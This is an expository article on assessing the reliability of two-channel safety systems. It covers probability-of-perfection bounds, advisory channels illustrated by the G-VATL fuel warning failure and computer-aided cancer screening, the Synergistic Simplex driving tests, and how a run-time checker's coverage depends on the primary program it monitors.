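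Efforts to make the channels different can also increase C. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements, which would affect every channel.

Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a way to avoid C when it serves only to cover linked beliefs. The assessor states a limit for each channel and a degree of confidence in it. Their rule, as quoted by Littlewood and Rushby, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the pfd of A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that the pnp of B is below 10⁻⁴. If both statements are true, the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. The chance that at least one is false is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, however closely the two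 beliefs are linked, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

Despite this confidence, the average pfd could be as high as about 5%, because the assessor's two statements leave open a 5% chance that both channels are useless and the system fails on every demand. To draw a strong conclusion about safety, the assessor needs very small doubts as well as very small claimed probabilities, or further evidence about how bad things could be if a claim is wrong.

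### What could justify a number for imperfection?

Engineers can measure P(A) by testing the channel on demands drawn from realistic operation, as they did with the primary system at Sizewell B. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible for probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴. No comparable experiment can measure P(B), because testers would have to try every possible demand.

The evidence has to come mainly from the design. Littlewood and Rushby would look for a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a machine-checked proof that the channel satisfies it, and tests with no failures. Assessors also have to consider whether the proof covers only the algorithm or also the executable code, and perhaps the sensors and actuators. A simple design makes this evidence more convincing.

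Assessors could estimate the pnp by listing the ways such evidence might mislead them. Suppose they allow 0.5% for an error in the formal specification of B, 0.2% for an error in the proof tool and 0.3% for a fault in some part the proof does not cover. The pnp is then at most 1%, though each of these percentages is still a judgement. A misunderstanding that also affects A would belong in C.

The claim is also fragile. If A fails in a final test, assessors can simply raise their estimate of its pfd. If B fails once, it is definitely imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers must replace the whole channel. (They accept ordinary debugging earlier in development.)

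Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a probability of non-perfection (pnp) from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ is credible. They admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities, so they do not know what values assessors would choose in practice. Their main precedent is aircraft software. Regulators already allow the most carefully developed programs to perform functions that may fail no more than once in a billion hours, and experience has so far supported this practice. Littlewood and Rushby argue that certification is best understood as collecting evidence that the software may be perfect. The software's overall probability of failure is then at most its pnp multiplied by the probability that it would fail if imperfect, so even a moderate pnp helps.

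When they presented these ideas, some listeners were sceptical. One difficulty is what the pnp means, since a finished program either contains a critical fault or does not. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, they consider all the programs that a similar team, using the same process, might have produced for the same problem. The pnp is the proportion of those programs that are faulty.

This reply explains what the number means but gives no practical way to check it. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a team's channels are imperfect, an assessor would need to know that about 300 comparable channels were all perfect. For a pnp of 10⁻⁴, the assessor would need about 30,000.

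Claiming an extremely low pnp does little to improve the bound. With C at 10⁻⁵ and P(A) at 10⁻³, a pnp of 10% gives a system pfd of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Reducing the pnp to 1% lowers the pfd more than fivefold, to 2 × 10⁻⁵, but reducing it further to 0.1% cuts the pfd by less than half. Assessors who distrust a pnp of 10⁻⁴ can therefore use 10⁻² and lose little, as long as they also accept a conventional claim limit.

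### Channels that are almost perfect

Zhao and colleagues report from their earlier work that a channel that has passed a million tests is not necessarily more likely to be perfect than one that has passed ten. A long run without failures could mean that the channel is perfect or that it has a fault that very rarely causes a failure. If the assessor's initial beliefs allow for a small enough failure rate, no number of tests can distinguish the two, and in the worst case even an infinite number adds no confidence in perfection.

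Littlewood and Rushby cite a more encouraging result, also by Littlewood and Povyakalo, that growing evidence of failure-free operation should strengthen belief in perfection. The two results assume different amounts of prior belief. Zhao and colleagues ask assessors for only a few prior beliefs, since they can rarely supply more, and then make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

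They address this by replacing perfection with quasi-perfection. A channel is quasi-perfect if its pfd is below ε, a number small enough that the channel will probably never fail in its lifetime. For example, a reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. If ε is about 10⁻⁴, a quasi-perfect channel has at least a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands correctly.

Let p_B now be the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. If B is quasi-perfect, the system fails no more often than B does, so its pfd is at most ε. Otherwise, the system may fail whenever A does. Together these give

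P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

Tests can now provide real support, because a channel that is not quasi-perfect must have a pfd of at least ε. If ε is 10⁻⁴, such a channel has at most a 1% chance of passing 46,000 tests in a row. However, the extra term raises the bound. With p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵ for a possibly perfect channel but about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for a possibly quasi-perfect one with ε at 10⁻⁴. An ε of 10⁻⁷ would add almost nothing to the bound, but the same assurance would take about 46 million tests.

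Zhao and colleagues show that their bound is less pessimistic than the earlier one for some combinations of figures. Their bound is most useful when a moderate pfd is enough and engineers can run many tests. For a target pfd such as 10⁻⁷, most of the confidence in B must still come from its design.

### The cost of letting either channel act

A channel that can shut down a reactor when the other fails can also shut it down for no reason. A missed shutdown requires a demand, and demands are rare. A false alarm can happen at any time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore compare the two by their rates:

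risk per year ≤ c × d × (C + P(A) × P(B)) + c_A × F_A + c_B × F_B × P′(B)

Here d is the number of demands per year, and c is the cost of a missed shutdown. F_A is the yearly rate of false alarms from A, and c_A is the cost of each. P′(B) is the probability that B is imperfect with respect to false alarms, F_B is its rate of false alarms if it is, and c_B is the cost of each. c_A and c_B may differ because the channels may stop the reactor in different ways, for example by dropping the control rods or by adding a substance that absorbs neutrons.

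If there is one demand a year and the bound on the pfd is 2 × 10⁻⁵, the system misses at most one shutdown in 50,000 years on average. If B has a 1% chance of being imperfect with respect to false alarms, and an imperfect B would raise one every ten years, the expected rate of false alarms from B is one in 1,000 years, or 50 times the bound on missed shutdowns. This is acceptable at a nuclear power station, because an unnecessary shutdown costs money while a missed one could release radiation.

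The balance changes when the protective action is itself dangerous. In this example, B's false alarms would contribute more risk than the remaining missed demands if a false alarm did more than one-fiftieth as much harm as a missed demand. Designers may then limit B to giving warnings, but the bound no longer applies because protection also depends on someone acting on them.

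## What is lost when one channel can only advise?

Either the simple channel or the complex one can be the adviser. In a cockpit, a simple checker usually raises an alarm, and the pilots or the primary decide how to respond. Protection then depends on people or software for which engineers have weaker evidence than they have for the checker. In a car, the complex channel might advise instead. For example, learned perception could report a pedestrian to a conventional braking system that makes the final decision. The trusted channel stays in charge, but it may reject a correct report of a hazard that it cannot detect itself.

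### The chance that advice leads to action

Suppose a protection system has one channel, T, that can bring the system to a safe state, and another, A, that can only advise. Let r be the probability that correct advice from A leads to the right action when T has failed. If T works, the system is safe, leaving aside for now the harm that wrong advice can do. If T and A both fail, nothing protects the system. If T fails and A is right, the system still fails with probability 1 − r. Adding the two dangerous cases gives

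P(system fails) = P(both fail) + (1 − r) × P(T fails, A is right)

If r is 1, this is the formula for a one-out-of-two (1oo2) system. If r is 0, the two terms add up to the probability that T fails, so the adviser contributes nothing.

For an intermediate case, suppose T fails on 0.001 of demands, A fails on 0.01, and both fail together on 0.0001. (This is ten times the rate for independent failures, because channels tend to have difficulty with the same demands.) T then fails while A is right on 0.0009 of demands.

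| r | System's probability of failure on demand | Improvement over T alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 0.000109 | 9.2 times |
| 0.9 | 0.00019 | 5.3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.00055 | 1.8 times |
| 0 | 0.001 | None |

A better adviser cannot make up for a low r. If A never failed, the system's probability of failure at r = 0.9 would be 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, the same as when an imperfect A has authority. Advice can reduce the probability of failure of T alone by a factor of at most 1/(1 − r), which is ten at r = 0.9, even if engineers have shown that A is almost certainly perfect.

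The value of r also depends on much more than A. It is an average over the demands on which T has failed, which may occur when people are busiest or when T's displays look normal. A drill in which operators expect the alarm may therefore overestimate r.

Wrong advice adds another term. Suppose A wrongly indicates that no action is necessary, and let w be the probability that this prevents T, which would otherwise have worked, from protecting the system. The extra probability of failure is

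w × P(T is right, A is wrong)

In the example, A is wrong while T is right on 0.0099 of demands, 11 times as often as the reverse. If r is 0.9 and w is 0.1, the total is 0.00019 + 0.00099 = 0.00118, so the system is less safe than T alone. This adviser helps only if r is more than 11 times w.

Littlewood and Rushby analyse aircraft monitors on the assumption that something does respond to them. When a monitor raises an alarm, other components ignore the output of the subsystem it watches, and a larger system has to make up for the lost function. Their bound on the rate of undetected failures is

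M + F × P

where F is the primary's failure rate, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from anything the two share, such as sensors. If the response to an alarm succeeds only with probability r, P becomes roughly P + (1 − r). With P at 0.001 and r at 0.99, this sum is 0.011, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the response. Further proof that the monitor is correct would then add very little safety.

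### The fuel warning on G-VATL

On 7 February 2005, a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340-600 (G-VATL) left Hong Kong for London with 311 people on board. Each of its four engines drew fuel from its own tank in the wing. Two fuel computers kept those tanks topped up from others in the centre, the tail and the outer wings. Each computer rated its own health, and the healthier one acted as master, controlling the pumps and valves and sending any fuel warnings to a separate flight warning computer.

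The aircraft also had a backup device that measured the fuel level and sent its own low-fuel signal to the flight warning computer. However, that computer ignored the signal unless both fuel computers had failed.

About three hours after takeoff, the master lost its outputs to the pumps and valves, and its data connections to the warning system failed too. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) could not establish why. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), the computer probably remained master because the other computer's self-assessed health rating was even lower. The other computer was still sending some data, so the flight warning computer counted it as working and ignored the backup.

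The crew should have received a series of warnings as the tank for engine 1 emptied:

| Time (UTC) | Fuel in the tank | Warning the crew should have received |
|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | 17,200 kg | Fuel not arriving from the centre tank |
| 21:14 | 14,000 kg | The same warning again |
| 01:28 | 4,000 kg | Fuel not arriving from the tail |
| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | Fuel not arriving from the outer wings |
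| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Low fuel, from the master computer |
| About 03:03 to 03:07 | 840 to 704 kg | Low fuel, from the backup |
| 03:28 | 0 kg | None |

The time for the backup is estimated from the engine's fuel consumption rate. The backup would have given the crew more than 20 minutes to open the valves that connect the tanks.

No warning appeared. The fuel display would normally have shown a low tank in amber, but only on a command from the master. The pilots had looked at the display six times since about 21:00, never for much more than 12 seconds. The total was correct, and nobody required them to check how the fuel was distributed. They last looked at 03:02, for less than four seconds, when the low tank already held less than 1,000 kg.

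The crew first noticed trouble when the aircraft yawed as engine 1 lost power. While they were looking into a possible leak, engine 4 also began to lose power. The commander immediately opened the connecting valves, and engine 4 recovered. The aircraft still had more than 25,000 kg of fuel, most of it in the wrong tanks. The crew then began to transfer fuel manually, but the arrows that normally show a transfer in progress also depended on the master, so for several minutes they believed the transfer was not working. They diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely on three engines.

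In terms of the formula, T had failed and A was right, but a rule in the warning computer had set r to zero. The rule admitted the backup's advice only after the system had detected the failure of both main computers. It therefore excluded the advice when a main computer had failed without the system detecting it, which is when a second source is most useful. The commander's quick response to engine 4 suggests that the crew would probably have acted on a low-fuel warning if they had received one.

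The AAIB does not explain why Airbus designed the rule this way. Littlewood and Rushby think it was probably to avoid false alarms, because a working fuel computer has data from more sensors and can judge the fuel level more accurately. This is plausible. The main computers calculated the mass of the fuel, whereas the backup reacted to its volume, so the mass at which the backup gave a signal varied with temperature and density. The backup was also set to react later than the main warning, so it would have added little while the main computers were working. But a false low-fuel warning would only have sent the pilots to their standard procedures, which is a small drawback compared with the benefit of detecting an unnoticed failure.

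A checker with the authority to act failed on the same flight. Each fuel computer contained an extra processor that calculated the fuel quantities in a different way. If it detected that a low-fuel warning was missing, it was supposed to cut off the computer's outputs so that the other computer would take over. A programming error in that version of the software prevented this.

In March 2005, the AAIB recommended that the backup signal should trigger a warning whatever the condition of the other fuel systems. It also recommended that a computer with failed outputs should never be master. Airbus changed the wiring and software so that either source could trigger the low-fuel warning. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring fuel distribution as well. On G-VATL, such a monitor could have raised the alarm hours earlier, and they think it would be unlikely to cause false alarms.

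### What regulators asked for

European rules already required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters, but not on large aeroplanes. The AAIB asked European and American regulators to require one on large aeroplanes too.

A fatal accident that August strengthened the case for the request. An ATR 72 operated by Tuninter ran out of fuel near Sicily, and 16 of the 39 people on board died. FlightGlobal reported that the aircraft had a fuel gauge meant for a different model, the ATR 42, which showed at least 1,800 kg too much. The same wrong reading kept the low-fuel warning silent. Unlike on G-VATL, where the adviser was right but had no effect, the gauge and the warning failed together. The accident therefore belongs to the first term of the formula, and a higher r would not have helped.

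In 2011, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed requiring an alert to the crew when a tank that feeds an engine has only enough fuel for 30 minutes of cruising. The proposal also required that no single failure affect both this alert and the fuel gauge. The US Federal Aviation Administration objected that such an alert has limited value when the nearest airport is more than 30 minutes away. EASA replied in its *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2011-13* (2012) that this was a last-chance alert, and that crews should already have received alerts about leaks and abnormal transfers while they still had time to respond.

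The rule does not require a particular architecture, so designers can still share some components between the gauge and the alert. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 12 Explanatory Note* (2012) records the rule's adoption.

### When a person receives the advice

Connecting the backup on the A340 let the warning reach the pilots, but r also includes the chance that they respond correctly, which depends partly on their experience with earlier warnings. According to the AAIB, A340 crews could expect a fault message from a fuel computer on about half of their flights. The messages usually appeared because the clocks of two processors had drifted apart, and a reset normally cleared them. Pilots and mechanics came to treat these messages as routine. On G-VATL, one appeared shortly after takeoff and a reset failed to clear it, but the crew were not particularly concerned.

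Besides raising false alarms, an advisory tool can increase its users' errors. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, drew on their studies of breast cancer screening. Specialists called readers examine X-ray images and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. A computer tool marks areas that may show cancer, but the reader makes the decision. Earlier studies had found that the tool either helped on average or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by others.

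An illustrative example shows how a tool can change many decisions and still seem to have no effect. Suppose that 1,000 of the women screened have cancer:

| | Tool marks the cancer | Tool does not mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Reader would find it without the tool | 650 | 150 |
| Reader would miss it without the tool | 150 | 50 |

If readers act on half of the marks on cancers they would otherwise have missed, the tool prevents 75 missed diagnoses. But if the lack of a mark persuades readers to dismiss half of the cancers that only they would have found, the tool causes another 75. Both r and w are then 0.5, and the average error rate does not change.

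People often blame such errors on complacency, meaning that users trust the computer too much and stop paying attention. Alberdi and colleagues found harmful effects even among readers who said that they distrusted the tool, and they describe three other ways in which it could lead a reader to miss a cancer:

- The reader may search the image less thoroughly.
- The reader may treat the absence of a mark as evidence against cancer, although the designers meant the marks only to draw attention.
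- The reader may demand stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman whose image has no mark.

A more sensitive tool usually produces more false marks, which can also leave readers with less time and attention for the rest of the image. Making the tool better at detecting cancer can therefore reduce readers' own ability to find it, and they may do worse even on images that the tool has marked correctly. The formula omits this effect because it treats T's reliability as fixed, but when T is a person, having an adviser can change how reliable that person is.

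Warning people that the advice may be wrong does not necessarily stop them from relying on it too much. Alberdi and colleagues describe laboratory experiments by Linda Skitka and others, in which students monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid. The experimenters told them that the aid was imperfect but that the other instruments were completely reliable. Many students still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it, and those with an imperfect aid were more likely to make errors than those without one.

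To estimate r, engineers therefore need to know how the same kinds of users decide similar cases with and without the advice, separating cases in which the advice was right from those in which it was wrong. They cannot estimate it by asking users whether they trust an adviser, or by comparing average error rates. Ideally, the cases should also be as rare in the test as in practice, which is difficult for an alarm that a pilot may hear once in a career.

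### Giving advice more force

Designers can recover much of the lost protection by giving the adviser authority in one direction. Suppose A can shut a reactor down but cannot stop T from doing so. Nobody has to agree with A, so r is 1. If A wrongly indicates that all is well, T can still act, so w is 0. The system is then an ordinary 1oo2 system, with the drawback that A's false alarms also shut the reactor down. If an unnecessary shutdown does no harm, even a complex channel with little evidence of its reliability can safely have this power.

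The breast screening procedure had a rule of this kind. A reader who had decided to recall a woman before seeing the computer's marks was not supposed to reverse the decision afterwards, so the marks could add recalls but not cancel them. Readers could get around the rule without breaking it by waiting for the marks before deciding about a doubtful image. One-way authority is easier to enforce between machines, because engineers can prevent A's output from reaching T.

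Giving A the power to act also requires an action that is safe whenever A might call for it. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main displays for a time. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified. A warning would have been safer, because the pilots could have ignored it. Where the full protective action is dangerous, designers can let the adviser take a milder one. For example, it could be allowed to reduce a vehicle's speed but not to raise it.

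Another approach is for T to check A's advice before acting on it. This works well when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a complex planner can propose a route around an obstacle, and a simple checker can confirm that the route is clear. Because T rejects advice that fails its check, w can be very small.

Checking helps much less with r. If T's sensors cannot detect a pedestrian, T cannot confirm A's report of one either. T may therefore be unable to verify the advice it most needs. A reasonable compromise is for T to act cautiously on an unverified warning but never to become less cautious because of an unverified reassurance.

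Designers can also make advice harder to ignore. AECL eventually did this by requiring a full reset of the Therac-25. Airlines do it with a rule. Alberdi and colleagues note that pilots must treat every message from their traffic collision avoidance system as a genuine alert that needs an immediate response.

Measures like these raise r, but they also lead people to follow more of the wrong advice, so they suit advisers that are rarely wrong or whose mistakes do little harm. When false alarms are frequent, a compulsory response takes time and attention from other tasks, and operators have a strong reason to look for a way around it.

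### Advice in both directions

*Synergistic Simplex*, published in May 2026, combines several of these ideas in a self-driving car. As in its predecessor, Perception Simplex, a lidar checker can stop the car, but advice now passes in both directions. The checker sends the primary the constraints that the primary's plan violates, and the primary sends the checker the output of its learned lane detector.

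As in other Simplex designs, the proof assumes that the checker never approves an unsafe action and that the car starts in a state from which the checker can keep it safe. The proof does not depend on how the primary uses the advice. If the primary ignores the advice, the car stops, which is safe but delays it. A low r therefore makes the car less useful but no more dangerous, because the trusted channel can still act when its advice is ignored.

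The lane advice lets the checker release the throttle, instead of braking, for obstacles in neighbouring lanes. The team tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator. The primary was TransFuser++, a learned driving system that turns camera and lidar data into steering and speed commands. To imitate a missed obstacle, the team recorded its actions on a clear road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each system drove ten times with the obstacle in its own lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane:

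| System | Runs with a collision, own lane | Routes completed, neighbouring lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Checker with lane advice | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No system hit the obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The lane advice greatly reduced unnecessary stops, though the car was still slower than without a checker. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither protected system finished the route, because the test ended as soon as the car stopped.

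TransFuser++ cannot take the checker's constraints into account, so the team tested that link separately in another simulator, nuPlan, with a planner that can. The car got past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39 runs (74%). It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car entered the checker's braking zone. As with the fuel warnings, the advice helped only if it arrived early enough. The team has not yet tested both links in one car.

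The CARLA tests took place in daylight and clear weather, with no other traffic. They assumed that all sensors worked, obstacles did not move and the lane detector was correct. The last assumption matters most here because it rules out wrong advice. If the primary missed a parked lorry and the lane detector wrongly placed it in the next lane, the car might hit the lorry, whereas Perception Simplex would have stopped the car.

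*Synergistic Simplex* compares relying on the lane detector to relying on the brakes, as Perception Simplex did. But engineers usually have much stronger evidence that brakes are reliable than that a learned lane detector is. A brief lane-detection error may also be harmless on a straight road until a checker relies on it.

One-way authority cannot remove this risk, because the lane advice is useful only when it stops the checker from braking. The checker has no lane detector of its own, so it cannot verify the advice. The added danger depends on how often the lane detector misplaces an obstacle that the primary has missed. The experiments did not measure this rate, because the replayed faults affected only the primary's response to the obstacle.

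## Can a checker's coverage be known without knowing its primary?

The lane detector's average error rate is not enough to determine how dangerous its advice is, and checkers pose the same problem. Engineers usually rate a checker by its coverage, the probability that it catches a failure of the primary when one occurs. Popov and Strigini show that a coverage figure such as 90% depends as much on which failures the primary produces as on the checker itself.

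### Complete and partial checkers

In Popov and Strigini's model, the primary receives a demand *x* and produces an output *y*. The checker receives the pair (*x*, *y*) and either accepts it or raises an alarm. For a particular primary, checker and demand, the result is fixed. The model is probabilistic because nobody knows which demand will come next or which faults the developers have left behind. Popov and Strigini treat the primary as a random draw from all the programs the developers might have written, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of two versions.

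Their example is a program that calculates sin *x* for small positive values of *x*. It may be wrong by up to 5% but must never return more than 1. The checker has two rules. It raises an alarm if *y* is above 1, and also if *y* is more than slightly above *x*, because the sine of a positive angle in radians is always smaller than the angle. If "slightly" means 5%, the checker treats some wrong outputs as follows:

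| Demand *x* | Correct value | Wrong output *y* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.99 | 1.2 | Caught by the first rule |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.5 | Caught by the second rule, whose limit here is 0.21 |
| 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.5 | Missed |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | Missed |

An output of 0.5 is wrong on both demands, but the checker catches it on only one of them.

Popov and Strigini call this a partial checker, because even a flawless implementation of its specification would miss some errors. A complete checker's specification requires it to detect every wrong output without raising false alarms, so it can miss a failure only if it is implemented incorrectly. For instance, if the primary calculates a reversible function, a complete checker can apply the inverse to *y* and compare the result with *x*.

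Complete checkers are often unavailable. Van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla (2005), in *On the effectiveness of run-time checks*, suggest that most tasks may lack one. If a program only answers yes or no, the only easy check may be whether its output is one of those two answers. Designers can make a partial checker catch some of the errors it would otherwise miss by accepting false alarms, and in safety and security systems they may accept many.

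Because of these gaps, coverage depends on the primary as well as the checker. Suppose the same checker monitors two sine programs that receive the same demands and each fail on 1% of them. The first program returns a number above 1 whenever it fails, so the checker catches every failure and its coverage is 100%. Coverage is 0% for the second program, which returns zero whenever it fails, because the checker catches none of those failures. Popov and Strigini conclude that defining a checker's coverage requires assuming a particular primary or a population of primaries.

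### Why average coverage misleads

Coverage also varies from one kind of demand to another. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that the primary fails on demand *x*, and C(*x*) the probability that the checker catches the failure if it does. Popov and Strigini show that

P(undetected failure) = E[θ] × (1 − E[C]) − Cov(θ, C)

where E is the average over the demands of real operation. The first term multiplies the primary's failure rate by the share of failures that an average coverage figure suggests the checker will miss. The covariance corrects for any tendency of the checker to do better or worse on the demands that are hard for the primary.

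Suppose easy and hard demands are equally common:

| | Easy demands | Hard demands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary fails | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Checker catches the failure | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Undetected failure | 0.1% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

The primary fails on 5% of demands, and the checker catches the failure on 2.7% of demands, so its true coverage is 54%. Failures go undetected on the remaining 2.3%. Using the average coverage of 70% would put that figure at 1.5%, and subtracting the covariance of −0.8 percentage points corrects it to 2.3%.

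The figure of 70% is wrong because it gives easy and hard demands equal weight, although nine out of ten failures occur on hard demands. Testers can easily make this mistake because they often estimate coverage for each class of demand and then weight the estimates by how common each class is. They should weight them by how many of the primary's failures fall into each class, but they rarely know this.

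The simple calculation can also underestimate coverage. If the checker caught 50% of failures on easy demands and 90% on hard ones, its average coverage would still be 70%, but its true coverage would be 86%, and only 0.7% of demands would lead to undetected failures. Assessors usually do not know the sign of the covariance, so they cannot tell whether the simple calculation is cautious or optimistic.

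In the original example, improving the primary changes the coverage without any change to the checker. If developers reduce failures on hard demands from 9% to 1%, coverage rises from 54% to 70%. If they instead eliminate all failures on easy demands, coverage falls to 50%, although the system becomes slightly safer. A fall in coverage therefore does not prove that a system has got worse. One would expect coverage to fall in a project that finds bugs mainly through its checker's alarms, because the developers would remove the faults that the checker can detect and leave the others.

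### How a repair can make the system worse

A repair can also make the whole system more dangerous. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Van der Meulen (2008) gives the example of a program that should calculate (*n* + 2)(*n* − 2), which equals *n*² − 4. The checker raises an alarm if the result is greater than *n*². For *n* = 5 the correct answer is 21, but the program returns 27, and the checker catches the error because 27 is greater than 25. A programmer then changes the program so that it returns 23. This is closer to the correct answer but still wrong, and the checker accepts it because 23 is less than 25.

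Repairing the primary can also raise the overall rate of undetected failures. Suppose a primary fails on 2% of demands and the checker catches 95% of those failures, leaving 0.1% of demands with undetected failures. After a repair, the primary fails on only 0.5% of demands, but the checker catches just 40% of the failures that remain or that the repair introduced. Undetected failures triple to 0.3% of demands, even though the primary fails a quarter as often.

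According to Popov and Strigini, the only repairs guaranteed in advance not to do this are those that correct the program on some demands without making it fail on any demand it used to handle correctly. Developers cannot easily be sure that a change to a complex program meets this condition, and they have no reason to expect that a completely new primary will meet it. An assessor who has accepted a partial checker because of its coverage therefore has to reassess it whenever the primary changes.

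### What run-time checks caught in real programs

Van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla studied how coverage varies using programs from the Online Judge, a website run by Revilla where anyone can submit solutions to set problems. Thousands of people had written programs to the same specifications, and these programs contained real programming mistakes. For each of three problems, the researchers took each person's first submission and tested how many failures some simple checks would catch.

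The largest set contained 13,575 programs for a problem called "3n+1", which concerns sequences that begin with any positive whole number. An even number is followed by half of itself, and an odd number by one more than three times itself, until the sequence reaches 1. Each program receives two numbers and must find the longest sequence that starts anywhere between them. The team ran every program on all 2,500 pairs of numbers from 1 to 50.

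Some of the checks compared the output with a simple fact. For example, the length of the sequence must exceed the base-2 logarithm of the larger input, since repeated halving is the quickest way down to 1. Others reran the primary on related inputs. For instance, swapping the two inputs should not change the answer.

The team removed the worst programs one at a time and recalculated the results for the rest, to find out how the checks would perform with better programmers. The checks worked very well when many of the programs were unreliable. Once the average probability of failure fell to between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², they reduced undetected failures by a factor of one to four, depending on the check and the problem. The average reduction over this range was less than a factor of two for every check, so each caught fewer than half of the failures.

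The logarithm check's benefit depended on which faults were present. Over most of the range, it reduced undetected failures only slightly. When the average probability of failure was around 10⁻⁴, the reduction reached a factor of 3.2, because many of the remaining faulty programs failed when the two inputs were equal, and the check could detect that failure.

In another problem, programs had to decide whether one number, *j*, divides the factorial of another, *i*. (The factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) The team checked that a program answered yes whenever *j* was no larger than *i*. This check reduced undetected failures by a factor of at most 1.6 over the range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², equivalent to a coverage of about 38%. After the team removed all but the best programs, 447 correct ones and 21 faulty ones remained. The 21 all behaved the same way, and the check caught all their failures,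 so its coverage rose to 100% purely because the primaries were different.

In a second experiment in van der Meulen's thesis, carried out with Revilla, contestants wrote the 118 checkers as well as the 196 primaries. The primaries had to turn a string of letters into a palindrome by inserting as few letters as possible, so that "abcd" could become "abcdcba". The checkers tested seven properties of the result, and an eighth check combined them all.

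Two of the faulty primaries lost the last letter of the input, and three of the properties caught very different shares of their failures:

| Property | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| Every letter of the input appears in the output | 28% |
| Each letter appears at least as often in the output as in the input | 55% |
| Removing letters from the output can give back the input | 100% |

Five other programs inserted too many letters and failed on 54% of demands. A correct checker caught none of these failures, because no property required a program to insert as few letters as possible.

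At least 64 of the 118 checkers contained faults of their own, but on average they performed almost as well as a correct checker, except with the most reliable primaries. In this experiment, gaps in the checkers' specification did more harm than mistakes in their code. Some of those mistakes were also not independent of the primaries' faults. The most common one made a checker fail when its input contained control characters (non-printing codes), and some faulty primaries produced these characters.

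In both experiments, a second complete version of the program did far better than a check. For the "3n+1" problem, pairs of programs failed together about 100 times less often than single programs failed when the average probability of failure was between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. For palindromes, a second version gave an improvement factor of 25 to 100 for programs that failed on 0.1% to 1% of demands, while most checks gave a factor of one to three. These results give little support to the belief that checkers are effective because they are simple, although a second version costs much more to write.

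The figures should be treated with care because the programs were small, students probably wrote most of them, the checks were simple, and the tests treated every demand as equally likely. Van der Meulen also cites a 1988 experiment with a realistic command and control system written by professional programmers. Acceptance tests, spare program versions and other kinds of fault tolerance masked 74% of its failures. The contest programs are therefore better evidence that coverage is unpredictable than that it is usually low. According to the thesis, whether a check matches the faults programmers have made is fairly random.

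Measuring a check's coverage for one particular program would not help much. Van der Meulen and colleagues point out that a team that could test the program enough to measure the coverage would also have found the program's faults, and could correct them instead of relying on the check.

### A bound that needs no coverage figure

Littlewood and Rushby avoid coverage by asking whether the monitor is perfect. An undetected failure can occur only if the primary fails and the monitor is imperfect, and the assessor can multiply the two figures for the same reason as with two channels that can both act. This gives Littlewood and Rushby's bound for aircraft monitors:

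rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P

Here F is the primary's failure rate, P is the monitor's probability of imperfection (pnp) and M is the rate of failures from shared mechanisms. If the primary fails once in 100,000 hours, P is 10⁻³ and M is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The covariance drops out because the calculation treats coverage as all or nothing. A perfect monitor catches every critical failure, and an imperfect one is counted as catching none, even if it catches some.

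This works only if the monitor's specification requires it to catch every critical failure. The sine checker could be a flawless implementation of its two rules, with a P of zero, and would still miss an output of 0.5 when the answer should be 0.99. If the specification leaves out a share *u* of the primary's critical failures, the bound becomes roughly

M + F × (*u* + P)

If *u* is 5%, the bound in the example rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to about 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and improving the monitor's code would lower it very little. The value of *u* also depends on how the primary fails, so estimating it still requires knowledge of the primary.

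The requirement is less strict than completeness, because it applies only to critical failures. If a sine above 1 would make a machine dangerous and other errors would only make it inaccurate, one line of code could catch every critical failure. The decision rule in a Simplex design also meets the requirement, because it only has to reject commands that would take the machine out of the recoverable set. Its proof therefore still holds if the primary changes.

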